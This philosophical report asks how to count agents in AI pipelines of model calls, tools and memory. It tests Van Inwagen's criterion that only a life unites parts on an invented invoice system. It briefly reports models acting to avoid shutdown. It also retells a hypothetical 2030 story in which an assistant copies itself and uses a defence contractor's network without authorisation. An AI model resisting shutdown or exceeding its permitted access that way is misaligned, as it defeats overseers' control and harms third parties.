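# When a set of model calls counts as one agent, and whether Van Inwagen's life criterion can decide it

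## What is being counted, and for what purpose

Many AI products that look like one assistant to their users combine running copies of one or more trained models with ordinary software and stored records. Such a combination might be one agent, several or none, and engineers, lawyers and philosophers count in different ways. Here, an *agent* is something that acts to bring about a reasonably coherent set of goals in light of what it takes to be true. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) give nearly the same definition because they want to know which AI system a court should sanction when something goes wrong.

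Metaphysicians have long asked a similar question: when do several things make up one larger thing? The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives an unusually strict answer, which is that they do so only when their activity constitutes a life. A criterion this strict appeals to anyone trying to count agents among AI processes that have no clear boundaries. Whether it helps depends on what those processes are and on the purpose of the count.

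### From a model to a pipeline

A *model* here means a large language model. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) treats it as an abstract function defined by an architecture (a fixed sequence of calculations) and a set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The function takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The weights stay the same throughout.

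A *model call* is one request to a model and the output it returns. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), a post from the company that makes the Claude models, sums up the basic arrangement for developers as "one request, one model turn". The weights keep no trace of the exchange. For the next turn, the surrounding software sends the earlier messages again with the new one attached. (Providers can keep some of the intermediate calculation in a cache. That saves work, but the reply still depends on the same text.)

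A conversation that feels like talking to one partner is therefore a chain of separate calls, which may run on different machines. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares a chatbot to an agency of identical writers, any of whom may write the next line of your script while also working on other people's. Beckmann and Butlin note that one turn may run on a server in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and that a single chip can process many conversations in parallel. We therefore can't work out how many assistants there are by counting machines.

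An *instance* is a model running on one particular conversation or task, with its own *context*, the text available to it at each call. Beckmann and Butlin call this a virtual instance, as distinct from a physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model. Philosophers disagree about whether the model, the instance or the conversation has whatever mental states there are. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, picks an entity tied to the conversation.

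A *tool* is a piece of ordinary software that a model's output can trigger, such as a search engine or a payment service. The output contains a request in a fixed format. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and puts the result into the context of the next call. The cycle then repeats. Many engineers call any model running in this loop an "agent". The programmer Simon Willison, for example, quotes a definition from Anthropic that describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". This condition is weaker than the one above because it doesn't require a coherent set of goals.

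A *memory store* consists of saved records that later model calls can read and that outlast any one call. It may be a plain text file or an elaborate database. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, break its working into three operations: forming new records from what happened, revising the stock (merging duplicates, resolving conflicts, dropping what is useless), and retrieving what bears on the present step. They write the action that an agent $i$ takes at time $t$ as

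$$a_t = \pi_i(o_t^i, m_t^i, Q)$$

where $o_t^i$ is what the agent observes, $m_t^i$ is what it retrieves from memory, $Q$ is the task, and $\pi_i$ is the agent's policy, the rule that leads from these to an action. The index $i$ runs from 1 to $N$, the number of agents. Hu and colleagues set $N$ at one for a single model with tools and at more than one for, say, a planner with executors. That is a sensible convention for engineering, but the count goes into the formula as an assumption. Nobody can get it back out as a result.

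A *pipeline* is a set of model instances, tools and memory stores in which the outputs of some are inputs to others. Often one instance, the *planner* (engineers tend to say "orchestrator"), divides the task and hands parts of it to the rest. Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration*, a page of product documentation, describes a commercial version in which a lead agent can delegate to copies of itself or to agents running other models, with up to 25 of these side threads open at a time. Each thread has its own conversation history, but all of them share the same files and credential store. The number of units therefore depends on whether we count separate conversation histories or shared files and credentials, which would give many units and one unit respectively.

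Even a single agent in the engineers' sense has separable parts. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes splitting such an agent into a log of everything that has happened, a harness that calls the model, and a separate place where code runs. Engineers can replace any of these without disturbing the others. If the harness crashes, its process ends but the log survives, so a new harness can read the log and resume from the last event.

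Counting agents from the logs mostly recovers what somebody typed in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for monitoring software, has separate record types for invoking an agent and for executing a tool, but the application supplies the agent's name. If a developer gives four workers the same name, the log will show one name. In Anthropic's hosted service, "agent" means a configuration (a model, a prompt, tools and guardrails) from which a customer can start any number of runs. Usage was even looser a few years ago. Hu and colleagues recall that in 2023 and 2024 some researchers spoke of an agent as soon as a prompt got a model to call a calculator.

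### The invoice system

The following system is an invention, and it will serve as the test case from here on. A company uses it to pay invoices. It has nine components:

- one planner
- four workers, which run the same model as the planner
- one checker, which runs another company's model
- two tools, one for payments and one for search
- one memory store

Monday's run takes 60 model calls: 10 by the planner, 10 by each worker and 10 by the checker. Call 47, made by one of the workers, leads to a wrong payment of $9,000. The software then deletes the workers' contexts and keeps the memory store. We can't tell from this description why call 47 went wrong. The worker may have misread an invoice, followed a bad instruction from the planner, or relied on a false record in the memory store.

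The number of AI systems that took part depends on what is counted. There were 60 calls, nine components, six instances and two models, and the accounts department, which knows the whole arrangement under one name, would say there was one system. All of these counts are correct, but none is yet a count of agents.

Real cases are likely to be messier. Arbel and colleagues open with a story set in 2030. A user agrees to let an assistant speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends out a group of small, cheap models to probe nearby access points. A home-automation system and a crowd-sourced mapping service join in. Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The small models no longer exist, and nobody can trace the copy that authorised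 the routing. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains, and show that the answer differs depending on whether one counts by copy, company, function or degree of cooperation.

### Being one thing and acting as one agent

A person who asks whether the invoice system is "one" may be asking either of two things.

The first is a question about parts and wholes. Some things *compose* a whole when they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. Two things overlap when they have a part in common. If walls exist, the bricks and mortar of a brick wall compose it. The bricks alone don't, because the mortar is part of the wall and overlaps no brick. Van Inwagen's *Special Composition Question* asks under what conditions some things compose something, and it can be stated without mentioning goals, choices or actions.

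The second question is whether a thing, or several things together, acts as an agent. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton 2025) describes agency as a cluster of capacities that come in degrees: representing one's surroundings, having goals, forming expectations, making decisions, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this more or less without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and settles on a reef has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room. A grain of sand drifting in a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

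Answering yes to the first question does not settle the second. An electron, if it has no parts, is clearly one thing, but it pursues nothing. A patient in a deep coma is one organism and, for the time being, also pursues nothing. If someone proved that the nine components of the invoice system compose a single object, we would still need a separate argument to show that this object aims to get invoices paid. Chai and Railton make the corresponding point that every agent is a system but many systems are not agents.

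A no to the first question also leaves the second open. When two people carry a piano upstairs, they act together, but few would conclude that they compose a third thing. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, calls such a pair a plural agent, which we refer to as "they". On the philosopher Kirk Ludwig's more sparing analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Shared Agency* set out, when we sing the national anthem, each of us sings, and the group is not a further singer. On either view, people can do something together without composing anything, and the planner, the workers and the checker might pay an invoice together in the same way.

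The number of agents can also exceed the number of instances. Chai and Railton allow that an organised group of agents may itself be an agent. If that is correct, and each of the six instances qualifies as an agent, the invoice system could contain six agents and be a seventh.

One way to connect the two questions is to hold that only a single thing can have goals. Components that compose nothing then cannot be one agent, however well they cooperate. This view is respectable, but it is a premise about agents that needs its own defence, and no answer to the Special Composition Question provides one.

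Time complicates both. Beckmann and Butlin separate counting minds at a moment from following one mind through a conversation, and a pipeline raises the same two problems. One question is whether the four workers running on Monday afternoon are one agent or four. Another is whether whatever made the wrong payment still exists on Tuesday, when new workers start with fresh contexts and the old memory store.

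### Three reasons to count

The first reason to count agents is to attribute goals, which people do to explain what a system has done and predict what it will do next. A wrong count leads to wrong predictions, because people then attribute to a whole system a goal that only one part pursues, or miss a goal that the parts share. Arbel and colleagues give a current example. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because models have sometimes acted to avoid being shut down. This promise may give a model a reason to accept shutdown if goals belong to the model, but if each conversation has its own goals, saving the weights does not preserve the thing that has them.

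The second purpose is to assign responsibility. Somebody has to answer for the $9,000, and if we count wrongly, the wrong party gets the bill or the penalty. Arbel and colleagues distinguish two problems here. *Thin identity* is the link between an AI system's action and the human or company answerable for it. *Thick identity* is the sorting of AI components into lasting units that each have a coherent set of goals. The law would need thick identity to penalise AI systems directly. They illustrate the thick problem with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either behaves badly, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna does not deter Betty, and the law must treat them as two. If each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will willingly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and only a penalty on both will work.

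The third reason is oversight, meaning decisions about what to test, monitor and stop. A wrong count leads engineers to apply these measures to the wrong unit. Suppose a false record in the memory store caused the bad payment. Shutting down the worker behind call 47 would achieve nothing, because its context is already gone and Tuesday's workers can still read the record.

One count may not serve all three purposes. Beckmann and Butlin think that even the narrower question of where to locate minds in language models may have no single answer that proves clearly correct.

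This report starts with Van Inwagen's criterion because it could give a sharp answer to the question about composition. It first explains the criterion, why he holds it and what he means by a life. It then applies the criterion to the invoice system, first as he wrote it and then in an adapted version, where the test is whether a pipeline maintains itself rather than whether it is alive. After that, it covers tests based on shared goals and on group decision-making. It then uses these results to decide which count to use for each purpose.

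## How Van Inwagen reaches the answer that only a life unites parts

### What an answer has to do

Van Inwagen (1987), in *When Are Objects Parts?*, gives the definition of composing that we have already met, and it can be put in symbols. He counts everything as a part of itself, and a *proper* part is any part other than the whole thing. Write $x \le y$ for "x is a part of y" and $O(x,z)$ for "x and z overlap". Let $X$ stand for several things at once, as "they" does in English, and let $x \prec X$ mean that x is one of them. Then $X$ compose $y$ if and only if

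$$\forall x \prec X\,(x \le y)\ \wedge\ \forall x, x' \prec X\,(x \ne x' \to \neg O(x, x'))\ \wedge\ \forall z\,(z \le y \to \exists x \prec X\; O(z, x))$$

These are the three conditions given earlier, in the same order. If a house consists entirely of bricks, the bricks compose it. Its atoms also compose it, and so do its north and south halves, if such halves exist.

Van Inwagen finds it helpful to put the Special Composition Question in practical terms, asking what someone with unlimited power would have to do to get some non-overlapping material things to compose something. He rules out answers that use "part", "sum" or similar words, because an answer like "cause them to have a sum" would not help.

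An answer to the Special Composition Question would specify when composition happens, but not what composition is. Van Inwagen compares this to knowing that every number except 0 has a reciprocal without knowing what a reciprocal is. He calls the question of what composition is the General Composition Question, and he thinks it is much harder to answer.

He also makes two assumptions that matter later. The first is that objects are three-dimensional and last through time, so the cat he took to the vet in September is the same cat he stroked last week, not another slice of something stretched out in time. The second is that human beings are material things, made of flesh, blood and bone.

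Van Inwagen spends his 1987 paper rejecting the answers that come to mind most quickly. He says he has an opinion of his own but doesn't give it, because he couldn't defend it in so short a space.

### Contact, fastening, cohesion and fusion

Perhaps things compose something when they touch, or more precisely, when a chain of touching things from the group links any two of them. This has some appeal, because if you build a model of Salisbury Cathedral from ten thousand loose wooden blocks, you seem to have made something that wasn't there when the blocks lay apart.

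On the contact answer, when two people shake hands, an object shaped like a statue of two people shaking hands comes into existence, and it perishes when they let go. Van Inwagen thinks this is plainly false. He admits that he can't prove it, because he knows of no premises more plausible than the claim that no such object comes into existence. He adds that anyone who disagrees faces awkward questions, such as whether the same object comes back or a new one appears if one of the two later touches the other's knee with his elbow. Another difficulty, which he raises in a footnote, is that it makes no sense to ask whether two protons are touching, yet protons are parts of things if anything is.

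Contact is easy to undo, so perhaps the bond has to be firmer. Two things are *fastened*, in Van Inwagen's sense, when only a few of the many ways of pushing and pulling them would separate them without damage, as with a nut on a bolt. A watch's parts are fastened, so you can toss it about without it falling apart, unlike a house of loose blocks. Van Inwagen returns to the handshake and imagines that both people's fingers suddenly become paralysed, so that nobody can pull the two apart without hurting them. They are now fastened, but the paralysis hasn't created a new object made up of the two people.

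*Cohesion* is stronger still. Things cohere when nobody can pull them apart, or even shift one against another, without breaking something, as with two welded pieces of metal. For this case Van Inwagen imagines smearing his hand with fast-setting glue before the handshake. He thinks the two people, though stuck together, still don't compose a third thing.

That leaves *fusion*, in which things merge and no boundary remains. Two very smooth pieces of pure metal will fuse in a laboratory. In Van Inwagen's example, a mad surgeon cuts off Alice's left hand and her twin Beatrice's right hand and joins the stumps. The wrists match so well and heal so perfectly that some cells belong to neither twin in particular. Van Inwagen still counts only Alice and Beatrice and whatever parts they have.

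These four cases show that none of the bonds is enough to unite things of every kind. They don't show that mortar fails to turn bricks into a wall, because all four use living people, who may be unusually resistant to becoming parts of anything. Van Inwagen allows that things may sometimes begin to compose something at the moment they touch, but he argues that touching can't be the whole explanation.

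The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* describes a series-style answer, which gives each kind of thing its own bond, such as mortar for bricks and something else for cells. Van Inwagen objected that this breaks the rule that a part of a part is also part of the whole. A bearing that is part of a car's wheel must be part of the car, but an answer that lets only wheels and the like compose cars may leave the bearing out. According to the encyclopedia, Silva (2013) and Carmichael (2015) have since shown how to give a series-style answer without breaking the rule, so Van Inwagen probably dismissed such answers too quickly.

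Philosophers have also kept looking for a single bond that unites parts. *The Bound State Answer to the Special Composition Question* (Calosi 2022) assesses a proposal, drawn from physics, that things compose something if they are in a common bound state (roughly, a state in which pulling them apart takes energy from outside). Requiring a physical bond rules out scattered wholes, such as a bikini (the Internet Encyclopedia's example) or a set of programs running in three data centres.

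### Nihilism and universalism

The four bonding answers are all *moderate*, meaning that on each of them some things compose something and others don't. Two extreme answers remain. According to *nihilism*, two or more things never compose anything, so the only material things are simples (things with no proper parts). According to *universalism*, any things that don't overlap compose something, however scattered they are, so your left shoe and the Moon compose a single object.

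Van Inwagen argues that nihilism is false because he exists and is a material thing composed of elementary particles, not a simple. Nihilists will ask how he knows that he exists as one thing, and we will come to his reply.

He takes more trouble over universalism, which many philosophers he respects find obvious. He thinks it neither obvious nor derivable from anything obvious, and offers six premises that together contradict it:

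1. I exist today and was already in existence a decade ago.
2. I have never been anything but an organism.
3. Atoms compose every organism at every moment of its existence.
4. All the atoms that composed any organism ten years ago still exist.
5. If an organism has existed for the past ten years, none of its present atoms was among those that composed it at the start.
6. If universalism is true, the same things can't compose one object at one time and a different object at another.

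(The premises about atoms are slightly false, as Van Inwagen says. Some atoms decay, and some in the brain stay put for decades. He ignores this, reasonably, because nothing turns on it.)

Van Inwagen considers the atoms that composed him ten years ago, which we can call T. They all still exist, so if universalism is true, they compose something today, which we can call S. By the sixth premise, T can't have composed anything different in the past, so T also composed S ten years ago. But T composed Van Inwagen then, so he and S were the same thing. A thing can't later become distinct from itself, so he must be S today. Yet S is now a thin shell of atoms around the Earth, about eight thousand miles across, and he contains none of those atoms, so universalism has led to a falsehood.

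The argument depends most on its sixth premise, which Van Inwagen argues universalists must accept. They hold that blocks compose an object no matter how they are arranged. If the arrangement doesn't affect whether there is an object, it is hard to see why it should affect which object there is. The only alternative Van Inwagen can see is that any movement of the blocks destroys one object and creates another. A driver turning the steering wheel would then sit in a long series of slightly different cars, which Van Inwagen thinks is absurd.

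Van Inwagen leaves one reply open. The teaching handout *More van Inwagen* (2001) points out that this defence assumes that the same things never compose more than one object at a time. A universalist who drops that assumption can say that T always compose a dull object, which lasts as long as they do, and that they also composed a person while suitably arranged. The person is now composed of other atoms, and the dull object is the shell. This means accepting two objects in the same place made of the same atoms, but many philosophers already accept that for statues and lumps of clay. Van Inwagen also says that anyone who thinks of objects as four-dimensional may treat his conclusion as conditional. The argument is therefore good only against a universalist who shares his other views.

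If both extremes are wrong, some moderate answer is right, and Van Inwagen admits that he finds this uncomfortable. Any plausible moderate answer will pick out a causal relation, such as touching, and causal relations have borderline cases. He imagines a universe that contains only two one-foot cubes, which drift together until there is no definite answer to whether they are touching. If contact is what unites parts, there is also no definite answer to whether that universe contains anything larger than a one-foot cube. It is then unclear whether an object exists at all, whereas when we wonder whether a man of five foot eleven and a half is "tall", the man definitely exists and only the word is vague.

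Van Inwagen credits the philosopher David Lewis with this point and proposes that we accept vague existence. He eventually gave up classical logic for a logic with three truth values.

### The life answer and its price

Van Inwagen gave his own answer three years later in *Material Beings* (1990), where he holds that material things compose something if and only if their activity constitutes a life or there is only one of them.

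The clause about a single thing is needed for logical reasons. Everything is a part of itself, so an electron alone meets the definition of composing that electron. Without the clause, the answer would wrongly require the electron to have a life. The clause creates no new objects, because the single thing must already exist. Van Inwagen uses "a life" to mean an individual biological event that keeps itself going, like the one now occurring in you.

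It follows, given some assumptions discussed below, that every material thing is either a simple or an organism. There are cats and oak trees, but no chairs, planets, computers, corpses or brains. Your parts include simples and perhaps cells, since cells are alive, but not hands. Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, calls Van Inwagen's book immensely important but says that hardly any metaphysicians accept its central conclusion.

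Van Inwagen denies that his view contradicts what people ordinarily say. Someone who knows that the Earth turns can still remark that the sun has moved behind the trees. Similarly, "there are two chairs in the next room" can be true in everyday speech even though, strictly, there are no chairs. It is true because the next room contains *simples arranged chairwise*, in two separate groups. This paraphrase mentions only simples and their arrangement, so accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the existence of a further object.

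The paraphrase works well for one sentence at a time, but it faces two difficulties. Tallant (2013), writing against nihilists, who use the same device, asks when it is true that simples are arranged in one of these ways. He thinks the available answers either fail or undermine the reasons for denying that there are chairs. Nolan finds that the old puzzles come back in everyday speech. Suppose an antique car called Ridge has only three wheels, and its owner adds a garish fourth. Is Ridge now the whole four-wheeled car, or only the antique part without the new wheel? Van Inwagen can say that strictly there are no cars, and so no puzzle, but he allows that there are cars in the everyday sense, and in that sense the question returns. Nolan lists several possible replies and notes that Van Inwagen hasn't chosen one. A company might ask whether Tuesday's invoice system is the one that made Monday's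 payment. This is an everyday question of the same kind, and the paraphrase doesn't help answer it.

Van Inwagen also has another argument against artefacts. *There are More, or Fewer, Things than Most of us Think* (Noonan 2024) sets it out to defend its main premise. When a sculptor kneads a lump of clay into the shape of a man, most of us would say that a statue now exists. But if you knead clay idly, it might pass through the same shape. If giving the clay that shape created an object in the sculptor's case, it did in yours too, and so did giving it each of the other shapes it went through. You would be creating and destroying endless objects with your fingers, which Van Inwagen finds incredible. He concludes that the sculptor created nothing either.

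Korman and Evnine reply that the sculptor's intention makes the difference. Noonan sides with Van Inwagen here, because of a principle that Van Inwagen lays down early in the book and that Noonan calls the *brickyard principle*. It says that whether the bricks in a brickyard compose something depends only on the bricks and their spatial and causal relations to one another, not on anything outside the brickyard, including anybody's beliefs or purposes. Noonan doesn't accept Van Inwagen's conclusion, however. He thinks the argument shows that there are either far fewer material things than we suppose or far more, and he prefers more. If the principle is right, an engineer's intention that several components be one system is no reason to think that they compose anything.

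### Why not go all the way to nihilism?

Van Inwagen keeps organisms in his theory, though it would be simpler without them. If simples arranged chairwise can do everything we expect of a chair, perhaps simples arranged humanwise can do everything we expect of a person. He explains why he still accepts organisms in the "Unity and Thinking" section of *Material Beings*.

Many simples can support a sitter together, because the support is nothing more than all their pushing on one another. So "the chair is holding her up" can be true even if there is no chair. Van Inwagen holds that simples can't share thinking in this way, so where there is thinking, there has to be some one thing that thinks. He thinks, so he exists, and he is a material thing but not a simple. His thinking therefore shows, in words from the book that Wartick quotes in *Book Review*, that there is "at least one composite material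 object". Van Inwagen then asks what binds together the simples that compose him, and finds it plausible that they are bound because their activities constitute a life.

This supplies what the quick dismissal of nihilism lacked. It depends on the claim that many things can't share in thinking, which Van Inwagen treats more as something we can see to be true than as something he can prove. A nihilist can answer that thinking looks very much like shared work, since billions of nerve cells each do a little and no single cell has the thought. Van Inwagen's best response is that this describes how the thinking gets done but not who does it. People who find it evident that a pain must be somebody's pain will side with him. I don't know of a neutral way to decide the matter.

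Even if Van Inwagen is right that I am a composite thing, it doesn't follow that life is what unites composite things. Oak trees and bacteria are alive but presumably don't think, so the argument from thinking gives no direct reason to believe that they exist. Wartick asks why whatever thinks must be alive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* (2011) mentions a rival view on which conscious beings are the only composite things, and the argument from thinking supports that view at least as well as the life answer. If there are no borderline cases of consciousness, the rival view also has an advantage, because it avoids cases where it is vague whether something exists.

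One reason to favour life over thinking is that people survive dreamless sleep. If thinking united Van Inwagen's simples, he would stop existing whenever he slept without dreaming, but his life continues through the night. This supports the life answer only if he is an organism, which is the second premise of his argument against universalism and which he never claims to have proved. His reasoning also implies that if a computer system ever thought, in the sense that requires one thinker, it would be a composite thing without a life, and the life answer would be false.

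### Objections to the answer

The paraphrases all mention simples, and Sider (1993), in *Van Inwagen and the Possibility of Gunk*, asks what happens if there aren't any. Matter might instead be *gunk*, which means that every part of it has smaller parts. On the life answer, a world containing only gunk and no living things would have no material objects at all, although surely some of its gunk could have the shape of a sphere. Van Inwagen can't describe that sphere as "simples arranged spherewise", because the world has no simples. He needs such a world to be impossible, not just different from ours, because he offers his answer as a necessary truth. Sider replies that physicists found parts inside atoms and then parts inside protons, and could reasonably have supposed that this would never end. He argues that a theory of parts shouldn't make a reasonable scientific hypothesis impossible.

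Van Inwagen could accept that gunk is impossible and argue that the other answers are worse. That is consistent, and I think it is his best reply, though Sider finds the possibility of gunk too compelling to give up. Restricting the life answer to worlds made of simples would be a mistake. Some other answer would then have to be acceptable in gunk worlds, and it would allow composite things that aren't alive. Van Inwagen's arguments against rival answers don't depend on whether matter is gunky, so Sider asks why that other answer wouldn't be acceptable here as well.

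Markosian (1998), in *Brutal Composition*, argues that the Special Composition Question has no true, informative and finitely long answer. When some things compose something, this is a *brute fact*, one that doesn't hold in virtue of any other fact. He reaches this view by elimination, much as Van Inwagen reaches his own, and he hopes to keep the stars, chairs and bicycles that we all believe in. His view is compatible with the claim that two worlds alike in all other respects must also be alike in what composes what. He compares composition to goodness, which may have no informative definition even though two worlds can't differ in what is good without differing in some other way.

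Markosian's view has difficulty with small changes. Suppose someone slides a hammer head onto its handle a fraction of a millimetre at a time. If at some point the two begin to compose a hammer, it is natural to want an explanation of why this happened there and not slightly earlier, and on Markosian's view there may not be one. Van Inwagen can add that Markosian's argument by elimination succeeds only if the life answer fails too. One of Markosian's objections to that answer is that it leaves out stars and bicycles, which Van Inwagen's paraphrases are meant to address. So the two differ mainly over how much weight to give ordinary judgments about objects. Markosian's view offers no test for unfamiliar cases, and our intuitions about pipelines of model calls are much weaker than our intuitions about bicycles.

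Vander Laan (2010), in *A Relevance Constraint on Composition*, uses Van Inwagen's own brickyard principle to argue against him. A girl falls and scrapes her elbow, losing a little skin. Call the simples that compose her just after the fall B. Just before the fall, all of B were there, arranged in almost the same way, but they didn't compose anything, because the girl was composed of B together with the simples of the lost skin. Whether B compose something therefore depends on whether certain other simples are still attached. By the brickyard principle, those simples should be irrelevant, because they are outside the region that B occupy.

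Pointing out that the fall also jostled B doesn't help, because the life answer should also hold if, as Vander Laan supposes, a tiny miracle removes the skin and disturbs nothing else. Van Inwagen also can't easily say that B composed a slightly smaller organism inside the girl all along. There would then be two things before the fall and apparently only one after it, and avoiding such puzzles was one of the attractions of his view. *Material Beings* refines the answer so that a simple can be caught up in a life to varying degrees, but Vander Laan shows that the same case arises for the refined version.

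So the principle must be abandoned or at least weakened. Vander Laan thinks this is a serious cost, since it seems so clear that a thing's unity depends only on the thing itself. A defender might do better to weaken the principle. On the weaker version, whether some things compose something can depend on how they interact with one another and with whatever else they are directly interacting with at the time, but never on anyone's beliefs or purposes. The skin is then relevant to B, because it was exchanging blood and heat with them until the fall, while the sculptor's intentions remain irrelevant to the clay. Van Inwagen describes the irrelevance of outsiders' attitudes as an important special case of his principle, and his argument about artefacts uses only this part. The weaker version is less simple than the original, but it lets him keep both that argument and the answer that only a life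 unites parts.

Everyone, including Van Inwagen, takes his answer to imply that whatever has proper parts is alive. Pruss (2026), in *Does it follow from van Inwagen's answer to the Special Composition Question*, points out that this doesn't follow without two more premises. The first is that anything with proper parts is composed of two or more of them. The second is that if things have a life together, whatever they compose is itself alive.

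Van Inwagen gives a possible exception to each premise. The exception to the premise about proper parts is a world of four objects, A, B, C and D. B and C each have D as their only proper part, and A has B, C and D as proper parts. Any two of A's proper parts overlap, because they have D in common. Things that compose something can't overlap, so no two or more of A's proper parts compose A. A is therefore complex, but a condition on when several things compose something doesn't apply to it. The exception to the premise about being alive comes from some philosophers' belief that a heap of atoms shaped exactly like you sits where you are. On their view, the atoms have a life together and compose both you and the heap, but the heap isn't alive.

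The premise about proper parts can fail even if every object has a simple part, although Pruss suggests that this condition makes it safe. In his own four-object world, D is simple and is a part of everything, yet the premise fails. A different principle excludes such a world, namely that anything with one proper part has another that doesn't overlap the first.

Van Inwagen had in effect already filled both gaps in 1987. He takes a thing to be a proper part of something only if it and at least one other thing compose something, and in the four-object world no two things compose anything. He also assumes that any given things compose at most one object at a time, so if your atoms compose you, they don't also compose a heap. These are extra assumptions, as Pruss says, and a universalist can reject the second to escape the six-premise argument. But they matter only for the general claim that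 every complex thing is alive. If the question is whether several given components compose something, the life answer applies to them directly, and we need to know only whether their activity constitutes a life.

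## What makes an event a life, and when a life continues

### One particular event

Van Inwagen uses "a life" to mean a particular event, not the condition of being alive, which cats share with oak trees. Your life is a particular event in the same way that the Second World War was, and another war exactly like it would have been a different war. "The changing of the guard", by contrast, names a kind of event that happens again every morning. Atkinson (2016), in *A Reply to Anders’ ‘Mind, Mortality and Material Being’*, notes that Van Inwagen offers no general theory of events, though he calls a life a natural process.

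Van Inwagen thinks biologists should say what sort of process a life is, but they haven't agreed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on life, most people avoid the problem by ignoring marginal cases or accepting fuzzy boundaries. This does little harm with cats, which are alive on any account. But if it is unclear whether a virus has a life, then on Van Inwagen's answer it is also unclear whether the virus exists.

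Leaving the question to biologists also rules out some definitions of life. Pruss has suggested, without endorsing it, that a thing is alive if it has a well-being, meaning that it can be well or badly off. This definition could cover things that no biologist studies, and Van Inwagen's criterion excludes it unless biologists adopt it.

Van Inwagen describes lives in general terms, and Atkinson collects three marks from *Material Beings*: a life is well-individuated, self-maintaining and jealous. Atkinson treats them as a definition, so that any event with all three is a life. It seems safer to treat them as features that every life has, because if they were sufficient, biologists would have nothing left to define.

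### The three marks

An event is *well-individuated* when it is reasonably clear whether what we observe at two times or places is the same event. Suppose you see a cat asleep on Monday and a cat hunting on Friday. You may not know whether it is the same cat, but you know what would settle it. Conni (2004), in *Can Life Be a Criterion of Persistence Through Time?*, explains that it is natural to count the two lives as the same life if a continuous path through space and time leads from one to the other, and the life has propagated itself along that path.

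A flame can also follow a continuous path, but Conni notes that it is much less well individuated than a life. If you light a second candle from the first and then blow the first one out, you could know everything about the wax and the gases and still be unable to say whether the original flame is burning. The definition includes the word "reasonably", so being well individuated comes in degrees, and it can also be unclear exactly when a life begins or ends.

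An event is *self-maintaining* when its own processes keep it going. A fountain's jet is not self-maintaining, although, like an organism, it can keep its shape for years while new water runs through it. A pump drives the water, and nothing in the jet keeps the pump running.

Atkinson's claim that a life needs no external support is too strong if taken literally. A cat needs food and oxygen, and the biologist John Maynard Smith thought that staying alive requires a constant flow of energy through the organism. But the cat's own activity gets the food, breaks it down and uses it to maintain the organs that will digest the next meal. An organism can still maintain itself in this way when it has outside help with one function. A patient on a ventilator has a pump for breathing, but the patient's cells still use the oxygen to repair and run the body. Self-maintenance must therefore allow some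 dependence on machines, and Van Inwagen's contrast with the fountain doesn't settle how much.

Self-maintenance isn't enough for a life because, as Conni points out, flames and waves also maintain themselves. Flames are poorly individuated, and waves lack the remaining mark.

A kind of event is *jealous* when the activity of the very same things can't constitute two events of that kind at once. When two waves cross on a pond, they pass through the same patch of water, and for a moment the motion of the same molecules belongs to both. Van Inwagen holds that this can't happen with lives. If the activity of some things $X$ constitutes a life $L$ at a certain time, and the activity of $X$ also constitutes a life $L'$ at that time, then

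$$L = L'$$

This allows one life to go on inside another, which Van Inwagen thinks happens all the time in animals. The activity of the atoms in a cat's white blood cell constitutes the cell's life, and the activity of all the cat's atoms, including those in the cell, constitutes the cat's life. The cell's atoms take part in both lives, but the two collections are different because one is only a small part of the other.

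Under the jealousy rule, what all the cat's atoms are doing now can't also constitute the life of a second cat in the same place. As stated, the rule allows two lives to share some atoms without either being inside the other, as may happen with conjoined twins who share an organ, though Van Inwagen thinks lives overlap only in special cases.

### How parts enter and leave

Van Inwagen compares a life to a storm, which moves as a unit while drawing in new air and leaving old air behind. A thing is part of an organism for as long as it is *caught up* in the organism's life.

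A carbon atom in a slice of toast is not part of the person about to eat it. After a few bites the atom is in the person's stomach, but it is still not one of their parts, because it is not yet caught up in their life. Enzymes break the starch down into sugar, which passes through the gut wall and travels in the blood to a muscle. When a muscle cell breaks up the sugar for energy, the atom is caught up in the person's life and is therefore one of their parts. Soon afterwards it is in a molecule of carbon dioxide, which the blood carries to the lungs. Once the person breathes it out, the atom is no longer part of anyone.

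Now suppose a speck of dust lands on the lining of the nose and comes out in a sneeze an hour later. A carbon atom in the dust may have been inside the body longer than the atom from the toast was in the muscle, but it was never part of the body, because the body only got rid of it.

There is no exact moment at which the atom from the toast becomes a part. Van Inwagen accepts this, and he also accepts that existence can be vague. Conni traces the vagueness to quantum physics, which leaves it unsettled whether a given particle belongs to something. That may be one source, but digestion is also gradual. Sugar halfway through the wall of the gut would be a borderline case even if every particle had an exact position.

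It doesn't matter where a part came from. After a blood transfusion, cells that grew in one person's body can become caught up in another person's life.

Pruss has used the same idea to answer the General Composition Question, which Van Inwagen suspected had no answer. On Pruss's proposal, one thing is part of another if the two are identical or if the activity of the first constitutes engagement in the life of the second. He can then define overlapping and composing in the usual way. He suspects there may be a simple counterexample, but he can't find one that isn't also a counterexample to Van Inwagen's own answer.

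### When it is the same organism

Suppose that the activity of some things $X$ constitutes a life at time $t_1$, and that the activity of some things $Y$ constitutes a life at a later time $t_2$. Van Inwagen's rule is that $X$ at $t_1$ and $Y$ at $t_2$ compose the same organism if and only if the two lives are the same life. $X$ and $Y$ need not share any atoms.

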